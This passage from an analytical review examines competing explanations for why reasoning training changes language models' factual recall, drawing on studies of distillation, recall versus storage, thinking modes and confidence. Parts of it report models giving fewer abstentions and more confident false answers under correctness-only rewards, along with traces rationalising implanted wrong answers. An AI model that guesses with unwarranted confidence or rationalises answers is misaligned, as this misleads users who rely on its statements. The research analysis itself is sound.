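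Distillation can also leave a model with fewer facts than it might otherwise have had, even without overwriting any. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, studied mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training in which a model keeps learning to predict text, but from a smaller, better selection. Their student model had one billion weights and had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Some versions learned only from the actual next token, as is usual, and others learned partly or wholly to match the probabilities a teacher model gave every possible next token. The distilled versions reasoned better than the others but recalled fewer facts.

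The reason is that the teacher's predictions were confident on mathematics but vague on general text. He and colleagues sorted facts into five groups by the teacher's uncertainty. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the most certain group and only 5% in the least certain. The teacher was therefore little help with most of the facts the student had still to learn. For the least certain group, distillation pushed the student towards the right answer only about half as strongly as ordinary training did. As a result, the student missed facts it would otherwise have learned, which someone comparing two finished models could easily mistake for forgetting.

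Even the losses that Kaplan and colleagues measured may not be overwriting in the strict sense. They tested facts only with ordinary questions, and they acknowledge that interference may block access to a fact without erasing it. A direct test of the overwriting view would list facts that a student can give before distillation, train the student on reasoning traces, and note which unfamiliar facts the traces contain. It would then check whether the student loses mainly the facts that resemble those unfamiliar ones, and whether it can still complete a passage like the one it originally learned each lost fact from. None of the studies above combined these steps.

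## The view that facts stay stored but become harder to reach

A model that gets a fact wrong may still have that fact stored in its weights. On the access view, large models store many of the facts they get wrong, and later training mostly changes how easily the models recall them. A reasoning model could then fail to say where Zijah Sokolović was born even though its weights still link him to Sarajevo.

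The memory model of Kaplan and colleagues helps explain how that could happen. In the made-up example, learning about Bergadena left Greece only 0.02 ahead of Italy as the answer for Milan, and Milan's own entry was still in the matrix. A prompt that also mentions Lombardy, or a little more training, might put Italy back in front.

### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues used an automated pipeline to write ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of these facts was that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

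Two of the ten supply the text that leads up to the answer on the page, typically about 100 words. In one, the model continues the text. The other ends with a question for the model to answer, because models trained for chat don't always continue a text as expected. Four more questions come without any passage. Two of these are direct and ask for the item that the page mentions later (where did Oasis play their first gig?). The other two are reversed and ask for the item it mentions first (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). The remaining four are multiple-choice versions.

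Thirteen models from the GPT, Gemini and Gemma families answered every question eight times. The grade of a question, $g(q)$, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out refusals and answers at the wrong level of detail. If $E_f$ is the pair of passage tasks for a fact $f$, and $Q_f$ the set of four open questions, the rules are

$$\text{encoded: } g(q)>0.5 \text{ for some } q\in E_f \qquad\quad \text{known: } g(q)>0.5 \text{ for every } q\in Q_f$$

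With thinking off, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts, although they had encoded 95 to 98% of them. Most of their errors on these facts are therefore failures of recall. Turning thinking on recovers 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that a thinking model can't recall with it off.

Smaller models store fewer facts. The Gemma 3 model with one billion weights failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the one with 27 billion still failed to encode 23%. The models that lost the most in Yao and colleagues' comparison had seven or eight billion weights. A good share of the questions such models get wrong probably concern facts they never stored, so the access view can explain fewer of their errors.

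The two rules also exaggerate the difference between encoding and recall. Suppose a model has a 96% chance of passing each task on a popular fact and an 89% chance on a rare one, whether the task is a passage task or an open question, and that each result is independent of the others. It would pass at least one of two passage tasks for 99.8% of the popular facts and 98.8% of the rare ones, a gap of one point. It would pass all four open questions for 85% of the popular facts and 63% of the rare ones, a gap of 22 points.

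This effect is smaller in practice because a model that gets one question about a fact right is likely to get the others right too. There is also a real gap, since on direct questions alone GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. It missed about one in six even when it didn't have to answer in reverse.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues measured a fact's popularity by the number of visits to its Wikipedia page, and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Earlier work, including Kandpal and colleagues', had treated poor performance on rare facts as a failure to learn them. Calderon and colleagues think failure to learn is no longer the main problem for the largest models,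 at least for facts on Wikipedia.

Their explanation is that recall depends on the conditions under which the model learned the fact. A rare fact appears in fewer settings in the training data than a popular one, so an ordinary question about it may not resemble any of them. The question lacks the passage in which the fact appeared, and this seems to matter rather than the question's wording. Calderon and colleagues compared phrasings close to the Wikipedia text with natural rewordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference in any of them.

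But a passage can also help a model guess a fact it never stored. For example, a hundred words about a Manchester band narrow down the clubs where it might have played first. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess this way, and they disabled thinking in the passage tasks so that the model couldn't work out the answer step by step. Some guessing surely remains, so 95 to 98% is better read as an upper estimate of the share of facts these models have stored.

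Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed. Researchers call this the reversal curse: a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer "What is B?" One explanation is that the model stores the link in only one direction. If so, reversed questions should also be harder in multiple-choice form, but they were easier for nine of the models and about equally hard for the other four.

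Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the link in both directions but can't always use it. The result can also be explained with only the forward link, from the band to the club. A model given the Boardwalk and four bands can check each band in turn and pick out Oasis. Under either explanation, the fact is in the weights but the model doesn't retrieve it when asked the open question, which is all the access view requires.

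None of this measures an effect of reasoning training, because Calderon and colleagues tested finished models. They found many recall failures in Gemma 3, which did not go through the kind of reasoning training that GPT-5 did. In that family, the share of facts that a model had encoded but could not recall without thinking was as high as 40%. Language models evidently have this problem before anyone trains them to reason, but we don't yet know whether such training makes it worse.

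### Raising recall with rewards

If many facts are stored but hard to reach, some form of training should make them easier to reach without teaching any new ones. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tried this with reinforcement learning. Ma and Hewitt had already rewarded a model for correct trivia answers, but they let it reason first. Yang and colleagues told their models to give only a short answer, so that better reasoning could not explain an improvement. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They also removed any test questions they found that covered the same fact as a training question.

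| Model | TriviaQA (%) | Natural Questions (%) | PopQA (%) | SimpleQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 → 69.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.9 → 65.9 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4 → 59.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

Accuracy rose substantially on every test except SimpleQA. A larger model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights, also improved, from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. Training on one test usually improved accuracy on another, except when either was SimpleQA.

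No training question shared a fact with a test question, so the models can't have learned the test answers during this training. They might have learned to phrase their answers in a way that the grader accepts, particularly on the ambiguous queries of Natural Questions. The grader was another model, Qwen2.5-72B, both in training and in the final test. On a sample of 200 answers, it never accepted one that human graders rejected, but it rejected some that they accepted. Its grades matched theirs on 89% of the answers from before training and 95% of those from after. If the sample is typical, the grader wrongly rejected about 11% of answers before training and 5% after, so about six points of the gain could come from correct answers becoming easier to recognise.

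That sample is too small to establish the size of the effect, and other results suggest that most of the gain on Natural Questions comes from something else. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers also teaches a model what a good answer looks like, but it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score only from 21.4% to 23.7%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only exact matches with the reference answer, and so pushed hardest towards the expected wording, raised the score to 25.1%. Yang and colleagues attribute that weak result to how rarely the model earned a reward under exact matching, so it is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning result.

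On PopQA, however, fine-tuning on reference answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 22.1%, almost the same as the 22.3% from reinforcement learning, and achieved about three quarters of reinforcement learning's gain for the other two models. A model can learn from examples what kind of answer each PopQA template expects and which answers are common. PopQA also has the most questions on little-known subjects of any of the tests, so the evidence that facts are stored but hard to reach is weaker for rare facts than for well-known ones.

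### Where the new right answers came from

Yang and colleagues looked for signs that the models could already produce the answers they later got right. Before training, they sampled 128 answers to each test question and counted the correct ones, a number they call the question's accessibility. They then took the questions the model had failed under greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token) and measured the share it answered correctly after training, called the repair rate.

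The repair rate on Natural Questions rose steeply with accessibility. Training repaired about 52% of the failed questions with 9 to 16 correct samples out of 128, and about 84% of those with 65 or more. It repaired between 6 and 13% even of those with no correct samples.

A set of 128 samples is small for judging whether the model lacked the facts it appears to recover in that last figure. If the model gives the right answer with probability $p$, the chance that it never appears in 128 samples is $(1-p)^{128}$. That chance is 28% when $p$ is 1%, and $p$ must be about 2.3% for the right answer to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Some of these answers were simply rare, and Yang and colleagues do not treat a count of zero as proof that a fact is absent.

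They also measured pass@k, with $k$ up to 256. After training, one or two samples were as good as 16 or 32 had been before. The trained models' advantage shrank as $k$ grew and was much smaller at 256 samples. We would expect this if training mainly makes existing answers more probable. A correct answer with a probability of 1% already appears at least once in 256 samples 92% of the time, so raising its probability to 60% greatly improves pass@1 but adds little to pass@256.

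Some of the answers that the model reached in 256 attempts may have been lucky guesses rather than stored facts. A model that picked one of 200 countries at random each time would name the right one at least once in 72% of cases. With a large $k$, it is easy to mistake luck for knowledge, especially on questions with few plausible answers. The repair rates are better evidence because they count only the trained model's first answer, which excludes lucky guesses on later attempts.

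Harder training questions produced larger gains, which is hard to reconcile with the learning of new facts. Yang and colleagues sorted the training questions into sets by how many of 128 sampled answers were correct, then trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from each set. On average, questions with no correct answers produced 83% of the gain from the full training set, compared with 70% for those with 3 to 64 correct answers and 31% for those with 65 or more. Easy questions teach little because all the attempts in a group usually succeed, which makes every advantage zero. Correct attempts at the hardest questions are rare, but some appear over repeated passes, and each has a large advantage over the failures in its group.

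The test questions concern different facts from those in training, so whatever carries over must be more general than the facts themselves. Yang and colleagues call it a stronger ability to recall, but they do not identify what changes inside the model. It could include getting better at choosing among candidate answers, which would also help a model that was only guessing.

Training did not improve accuracy on SimpleQA, which stayed at about 4 to 5%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of rewards, because a model that is almost never right has almost no correct answers to reinforce. A simpler explanation may be that models of this size never stored most of the facts, as Calderon and colleagues' results for small Gemma models suggest. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for the access view.

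### Knowledge arranged in a hierarchy

A comparison of DeepSeek's models seems more directly relevant to reasoning training. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Hierarchical Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and Mireshghallah (2025) asked models what medical codes mean. Code 57.95, for example, stands for replacing a urinary catheter that stays in place. Each question had four options, and the model's answer was the most frequent of three attempts. DeepSeek-V3 got 54.1% right, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 77.8%.

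Zhang and colleagues then prompted V3 to recall where a code belongs in the classification and use this to eliminate options. V3's accuracy rose to 71.7%, compared with 79.2% for R1 with the same prompt. The instruct version of Qwen3-235B improved from 54.2% to 63.1%, nearly the 64.1% that the reasoning version scored on the plain question. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the information behind these gains must already have been stored in them.

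R1 can choose the right option without having stored what the code means, though. It places code 57.95, for example, in a range that covers operations on the bladder, and only one of the four options concerns the urinary system. This method depends on having options to eliminate and a numbering system that groups related things together, so it wouldn't help a model recall the birthplace of a minor official.

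R1 also did worse than V3 when little navigation was needed. Zhang and colleagues gave both models pairs of patent codes and asked for the closest category containing both, along with the path to it. On the shortest paths, V3 scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy and R1 scored 0.725. R1 scored higher on paths of four or more steps, with a lead of 0.107 at six steps. These differences are rough because there were only 20 questions at each depth, but they fit the idea that reasoning training improves the search for an answer more than it improves direct recall.

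Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations. For each of 100 medical codes, they gave every model a question ("What is the description of the medical code 87.15?") and a statement with the answer filled in. At every layer, they recorded the internal representation of the last token and measured its similarity (at most 1) to the corresponding representation in the original pretrained model.

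For the instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B, the average similarity was 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements. It was much lower for the reasoning version, distilled from R1, at 0.808 for questions and 0.892 for statements. In every version, similarity was lower for questions than for statements. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that later training changes how a model processes a question and leaves its stored facts largely unchanged.

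The measurement isn't enough to support that conclusion. Because the statement already contains the answer, a model can represent "code 87.15 is contrast radiogram of sinus" in much the same way whether or not it could have supplied the last words itself. A comparison with false statements about the same codes would have helped to show whether the representation reflects knowledge of the fact. The contrast in the instruct model is also only 0.01. The first version of the paper reported a far larger contrast between pretrained and reinforcement-trained models, with questions at 0.65 to 0.73 in the middle layers and statements at 0.85 to 0.92. In the revised version, the reasoning model stays close to the pretrained one on both questions and statements.

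The distilled model fits the access view least well, because its representations of statements changed too. It scored 37.5% on the medical codes, far above the pretrained model's 22.1% but below the reasoning model's 48.2%. Zhang and colleagues read 40 of its wrong answers. In about 80% of them, the model used self-correcting phrases such as "wait" but kept its first guess. They conclude that distillation taught it the style of R1's reasoning but not the ability to search. That would be an access failure, but reading 40 wrong answers without comparing them to earlier correct ones can't rule out that the model lost some facts.

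These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. V3 and R1 each had their own post-training, and developers don't disclose enough about their methods for outsiders to separate the effect of one part from the rest. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and add a controlled experiment, in which they first taught a model new facts. Reinforcement learning on other data then enabled the model to produce some facts that it had often been trained on but could not produce before. Like Yang and colleagues' results, this supports the conclusion that training can restore access to a fact without presenting the fact again.

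### DeepSeek-R1 stage by stage

Yang and colleagues rewarded correct facts, and their success shows that the right reward can improve access to stored facts. Training on mathematics and code does not reward correct facts, so their result is little evidence about whether that kind of training makes access worse. Answering that question requires evidence from models as they undergo reasoning training.

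In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested R1 at several points in its training. The first checkpoint, Dev1, is the pretrained model fine-tuned on a few thousand long reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems turned Dev1 into Dev2. For Dev3, they went back to the pretrained model and fine-tuned it on a larger mixture of reasoning and general examples. A final round of reinforcement learning on both kinds of task turned Dev3 into R1. They also trained R1-Zero from the same pretrained model using only reinforcement learning. Chinese SimpleQA is a separate test of short factual questions in Chinese.

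| Model | Latest training | SimpleQA (%) | Chinese SimpleQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 30.3 | 66.4 |
| Dev1 | Imitation of long traces | 17.8 | 58.8 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 28.2 | 64.2 |
| Dev3 | Imitation of a larger mixture, from the pretrained model | 24.9 | 66.9 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 30.1 | 63.7 |
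| V3 | DeepSeek's ordinary chat training | 24.9 | 68.0 |

R1 scored lower on the Chinese test than both V3 and Dev3, its own predecessor. The last round of training lowered its Chinese score by 3.2 points but raised its English score by 5.2. Damage to stored facts would have to be oddly selective to produce that pattern, so refusals are a more likely cause. In the last round, DeepSeek trained the model on general requests and adjusted it to human preferences. If safety training made it refuse certain Chinese questions, each refusal would lower its score even though it still had the facts. This would be the plainest kind of access failure, though it would have little to do with learning mathematics. Only a count of refusals before and after the last round could confirm it.

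The change from Dev1 to Dev2 is more informative about the effect of reasoning training. SimpleQA accuracy rose by 10.4 points, or about 450 questions. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems is very unlikely to have taught the model who received an obscure engineering award, so Dev1 must have had most of the facts needed for those questions in its weights but failed to give them. Accuracy on the Chinese test also rose, by 5.4 points.

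Dev1 scored 12.5 points below R1-Zero on SimpleQA, although both started from the same pretrained model. This gap does not show that imitating the traces caused Dev1's low score, because Guo and colleagues give no SimpleQA score for the pretrained model in this comparison. That score may already have been low, and the imitation stage may have failed to raise it. The way Dev1 answered may also have lowered its score. A model that has only begun to learn to write long traces may lose track of its reasoning or decline to answer, and reinforcement learning would correct these habits while improving its algebra.

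Even so, ordinary reasoning training, without any reward for rare facts, made rare facts easier to obtain from a 671-billion-weight model that already had them. The much smaller DeepMath-Zero and MiMo-7B did far worse on TriviaQA after the same general kind of training. If those losses are also failures of access, the missing answers should still turn up when someone samples the trained models often enough or supplies a helpful passage. These methods did recover answers from Yang and colleagues' models, but those models had never been trained on mathematics or code. Neither their results nor those of Calderon and colleagues show which of the facts DeepMath-Zero no longer gives are still in its weights.

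## The view that reasoning improves recall on balance

The third view is that a reasoning model's recall should be judged by the answers it gives after thinking, because those are the answers users usually get. On this view, reasoning training may have damaged some stored facts or made them harder to reach, but it also taught the model to search its memory before answering, and this search recovers more facts than the training made unavailable. There is good evidence that searching helps, but much less evidence that the gain exceeds the loss.

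### The same weights with thinking on and off

Gekhman and colleagues tested three hybrid models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, and sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode. Half of the 2,000 questions came from SimpleQA Verified and half from EntityQuestions, which builds its questions from templates. They kept only four of these templates, such as who wrote a given book or whom a given person married, because each has many possible answers and guessing would rarely succeed.

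If $c$ of the 100 sampled answers to a question are correct, the chance that $k$ of them, drawn at random, include a correct one is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{100-c}{k}\Big/\binom{100}{k}$$

and the reported figure is the average over all questions. For a question with three correct answers, this gives 3% at $k=1$, 27% at $k=10$ and 100% at $k=100$. If thinking only promoted answers that a model already gave fairly often, the thinking-on and thinking-off curves would meet at large $k$. Instead the gap often widened, and in places thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k on SimpleQA Verified.

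To compare models, Gekhman and colleagues condensed each pair of curves into a weighted average of the relative gain, in which large values of $k$ count most:

$$\Omega=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k\cdot\dfrac{\text{on}_k-\text{off}_k}{\text{off}_k}}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k}$$

Here $\text{on}_k$ and $\text{off}_k$ are pass@k with thinking on and off. The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, gained most, partly because the gains are relative. A rise from 5% to 10% counts as a gain of 100%, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 20%.

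Thinking also helped most of the open models that Ma and Hewitt tested. On TriviaQA, GPT-OSS-20B's score rose by 15 points and Olmo-3-7B-Think's rose from 41.4% to 55.1%. The exception was a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, which rose only from 11.8% to 12.7%, perhaps because it had few facts to recall. It also scored about the same on a mathematics test with its trace (64.9%) as without (65.5%), so suppressing the trace probably didn't stop it from writing out its steps in the answer.

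Breaking questions into steps can hardly explain most of the gain on SimpleQA Verified, because 903 of its 1,000 questions are labelled as needing only one step. Gekhman and colleagues compared the questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning with all the others, and found no sign that thinking helped more on the complex ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they couldn't rule out that it gave no benefit on them. There were too few complex questions, however, to exclude a moderate difference between the two groups.

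### Extra tokens as room for computation

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so a reasoning trace gives it more computation before it answers, whatever the trace contains. To isolate this effect, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

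Gekhman and colleagues gave the model the filler phrase only once, still in thinking mode, to check whether it simply works better in that mode because its developers trained it more that way. The full-length filler did consistently better, so the extra tokens do help. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

With its real traces, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% (on slightly fewer questions). Filler therefore produced roughly three quarters of the gain in single-answer accuracy on the first set and a larger share on the second. This is surprising, because Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of thinking to recalled facts. However, they base this conclusion on pass@k over many samples, and the content of a trace may matter more for answers that the model rarely reaches.

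### Related facts that prime the answer

The other mechanism is priming, in which the model writes down related facts that make the answer easier to recall. When given a test question about the name of the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered "Jitari Malla" with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed the ten kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev.

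Gekhman and colleagues then took the list of kings from the trace, deleted the entry for the tenth king, and gave the model the rest as background with thinking turned off. The model correctly named Birendra. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king, so it was the nine other names that had helped, not the length of the text.

A plausible reason is that few texts say directly that Birendra was the tenth king, while many list the kings in order, so the ninth name is a strong cue for the tenth. This fits the idea from the previous section that recall works best in a context like the one where the model learned the fact. A trace lets the model write such a context. However, the example probably overstates how much priming helps, because the list also spares the model from counting. A question about a book's author has no such list.

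In the full experiment, another model extracted the facts from each trace and removed those that repeated the question or stated the answer. The remaining facts helped more than filler of the same length on both question sets, whether thinking was on or off. On EntityQuestions, replacing the full trace with the short list of facts worked just as well. Some facts might still have given the answer away, so Gekhman and colleagues also removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank, but the facts still helped more than the filler.

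Priming can only work if the model has stored the fact. Consistent with this, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues found to be encoded but not directly known, but at most about 20% of those that the models did not seem to have encoded.

### Invented facts in the trace

A model that writes its own cues can also write false ones. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct for 41.4% of the traces whose facts were all true, but for 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

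These gaps exaggerate the harm, because a hard question tends to produce both false facts and wrong answers. To account for this, Gekhman and colleagues compared traces with false facts to traces with true ones on the same question, using questions with at least ten of each. They plotted accuracy after false facts against accuracy after true ones and fitted a line, which had a slope of 0.84 on one question set and 0.86 on the other. They interpret a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts lower accuracy even when the question is the same. But random error alone flattens such a line when each point is based on as few as ten traces of each kind. The average difference in accuracy per question would be better evidence.

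It is also unclear whether false facts in a reasoning trace cause wrong answers. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models to memorise wrong answers to particular questions, and separately inserted misleading hints into their traces. Either change could alter the final answer, so the models draw on direct memory as well as on what they have just written. Some models, especially distilled ones, wrote traces that supported the implanted answer. A false fact in a trace may therefore result from a wrong answer the model was already likely to give.

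Choosing better traces raised accuracy in a simulation. When Gekhman and colleagues counted only traces that recalled some facts, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, and when all of those facts had to be true, it rose to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the same two filters raised accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8%. This is not a practical way to answer questions, since a checker with web search could have looked up the answer. Rewarding traces with true facts during training, as they suggest, is more promising.

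### Models trained with both stages

All of this concerns one set of weights at a time. For the view to hold, models must also recall more after reasoning training than before it. The most often cited evidence comes from Yao and colleagues, whose four models trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all improved.

| Comparison | SimpleQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) | What differs |
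|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 | Later training, and thinking |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 | Thinking only |
| GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 | Later training, and thinking |
| GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 | Later training, and thinking |

The Qwen comparison can't show the effect of training, since both scores come from the same weights. DeepSeek's gain on SimpleQA is about 200 questions, far more than chance would produce. The 32-billion-weight GLM model's gain on SimpleQA could easily be chance, although its gain on TriviaQA is less likely to be.

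A model can answer more factual questions correctly after full reasoning training, as DeepSeek-R1 did compared with DeepSeek-V3. But R1 wrote a long reasoning trace before answering and V3 did not, so the gain combines the effect of thinking with any effect the training had on the stored facts. Letting V3 think before answering too would make the comparison fairer.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) did roughly that with PopQA, the test of little-known subjects, in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, the revised version of their study of medical codes. When they asked for the answer alone, V3 scored 43.0% and R1 51.3%. When they told both models to recall related people, places and facts first, each scored 56.9%. Across the study's eight pairs of ordinary and reasoning models, this prompt reduced the reasoning models' average lead from 6.7 points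 to 2.8.

On PopQA, R1's advantage seems to come from searching its memory without being told to. Its equal score with V3 also suggests that its training caused no large net loss of rare facts, though the two models could have lost different ones. A modest form of the view may therefore be right for R1, in which training removed little knowledge on balance and added a useful habit. The habit doesn't always help, since the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 42.9% on the plain questions, the same as the ordinary version.

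The result also cannot extend to every reasoning model. DeepMath-Zero and the reasoning model made from MiMo-7B could also think before answering, but this did not make up for their losses on TriviaQA, whatever caused them.

### Why R1 can recall more and still hallucinate more

Li and Ng found that R1 hallucinated more than V3, although R1 scored better on SimpleQA. The two results are compatible because SimpleQA requires a model to recall obscure facts, which none of Li and Ng's three tests does. On TruthfulQA, one of those tests, a model's reasoning can lead it to a popular misconception even if the model recalls more obscure facts than it did before reasoning training.

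The two benchmarks also score abstentions differently. TruthfulQA counts "I don't know" as truthful, while accuracy on SimpleQA counts it as a failure. Suppose V3 answers 24 of 100 questions correctly, gets 56 wrong and declines 20, while R1 answers 29 correctly, gets 66 wrong and declines 5. (The numbers of wrong and declined answers are made up.) R1 would then recall more facts but also make more false statements.

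The two measures may diverge more on long answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) gives results on six tests that ask for long factual answers and score factual precision, the share of the claims in an answer that are true. Both R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, were less precise than their ordinary counterparts on every test, and the average drop was more than ten points. QwQ's answers contained more detail than its counterpart's, which may explain part of its drop, because a more detailed answer will include claims in which the model has less confidence. This cannot explain R1's drop, since R1 gave less detail than V3. Any claim that reasoning improves recall on balance therefore needs to specify that it applies to short answers.

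### Facts and reasoning in science questions

A model needs both facts and reasoning to solve science problems. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated which of the two holds models back. They fine-tuned two small models on about 462,000 of R1's traces for mathematics problems, which contain little science. They also had R1 work through science questions, extracted the general facts from its traces, and gave the small models these facts followed by the same questions. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

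| Model | Original (%) | Original, given R1's facts (%) | Trained on maths traces (%) | Trained, given R1's facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 53.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1 | 43.6 | 36.2 | 53.8 |

Giving the models the facts helped much more than training them to reason, and the two gains roughly added up. Li and colleagues conclude that accessing the relevant knowledge is a critical bottleneck. That seems right for models this small, but the bottleneck is probably less severe than the experiment suggests. R1 chose the facts while solving each question, and knowing which facts matter is part of solving it. The small models may also have already stored many of these facts but failed to use them.

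Li and colleagues also extracted the facts that the maths-trained models mentioned when answering science questions, then tested the original and trained versions of each model on those facts. Qwen's accuracy went from 72.3% to 73.0% on facts from GPQA questions and from 82.5% to 81.5% on facts from MMLU-Pro, a broader exam. Llama's fell from 70.9% to 68.9% on the GPQA facts and from 74.5% to 74.1% on the MMLU-Pro facts. So the original models already stored about as many of these facts as the trained ones did.

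The trained models were nevertheless better at recalling useful facts. The original Qwen scored 59.0% on MMLU-Pro when Li and colleagues gave it the facts from its own traces, and 63.7% when they gave it the facts from the trained version's traces. This is some of the best evidence for the view, because the same researchers trained the models on known data, and the improvement came from training on mathematics rather than science.

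The quiz is a fair test of whether mathematics training added these facts, but a poor test of whether it removed others. It covered only facts that the trained models had written in their traces, and a fact that a model had lost would be unlikely to appear there.

### What a gain with thinking on can hide

The same problem affects the view as a whole, because a model can score higher with thinking on even if reasoning training lowered its score with thinking off. Qwen3-32B scored 61.1% on TriviaQA with thinking off and 65.1% with it on. Yao and colleagues don't report its score just before reasoning training, but suppose it was 64%. The training would then have reduced direct recall by about three points, while a user who always left thinking on would still see a gain of about one point.

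Defenders of the view can reply that this hardly matters if people use the model with thinking on, but often they don't, because thinking takes time and money and a plain factual question doesn't seem to need it. Developers who turn thinking off for such questions, or automatically send them to a faster mode, are therefore the most exposed to the problem. Calderon and colleagues found that the leading models could recall 10 to 20% of the tested facts only by thinking. Rare facts depended on it most. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

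People who ask for long answers may still get factual errors when thinking is on. A model that writes a biography or a report makes dozens of claims after a single reasoning trace. The trace can't have covered each claim carefully, so the model must recall many dates and names directly as it writes. That may be one reason R1 and QwQ did worse on long answers, but nobody has tested this explanation by comparing claims the models had thought about with claims they had not. The risk is lowest for people who ask for one fact at a time and let the model think first.

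## The view that models lose their sense of what they do not know

The fourth view is that reasoning training leaves most stored facts in place and accessible but makes the model worse at telling what it knows from what it doesn't. If it doesn't know where Zijah Sokolović was born, for example, it might name the wrong town when "I don't know" would be more useful. Such a model could recall as many facts as before and still give more false answers, which might be what happened with OpenAI's o3.

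The view combines two claims, that the model becomes less likely to abstain when it should and that its calibration worsens, meaning its confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether it is right. A model could get worse in one respect and not the other, and researchers have mostly tested the two claims separately.

### Why guessing pays

Ordinary RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is $p$ for guessing and 0 for declining to answer. Guessing is therefore better whenever it has any chance of being right.

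A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else can make a model less likely to decline, but never more likely. Suppose that in eight attempts at a problem, a model gives five wrong answers, declines twice and guesses correctly once. The average reward is 0.125, so the correct guess has an advantage of +0.875 and every other attempt, including the two in which it declined, has an advantage of −0.125. The update therefore makes declining less likely. If the guess had been wrong too, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from declining.

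This argument is convincing about the direction of the pressure but not about its strength. The update can discourage abstention only if the model sometimes abstains during training, and it may rarely do so on mathematics problems that all have answers. A model might also learn to attempt every algebra problem and still decline questions about minor officials. The argument doesn't apply directly to distillation, which involves no reward, although a student model could learn from its teacher not to abstain.

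The reward also ignores how confident the model sounds. "It is certainly 12" and "it may be 12" earn the same, so the model has no incentive to state its confidence accurately. Confidence measured by repeated sampling should rise, because the update makes rewarded answers more probable. A model could earn just as much by dividing its probability among several correct responses as by giving it all to one, so Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) go too far in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* when they argue that any optimal model does the latter unless something keeps the outputs varied. But when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, its average confidence on competition problems did rise, from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

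### A reward that includes confidence

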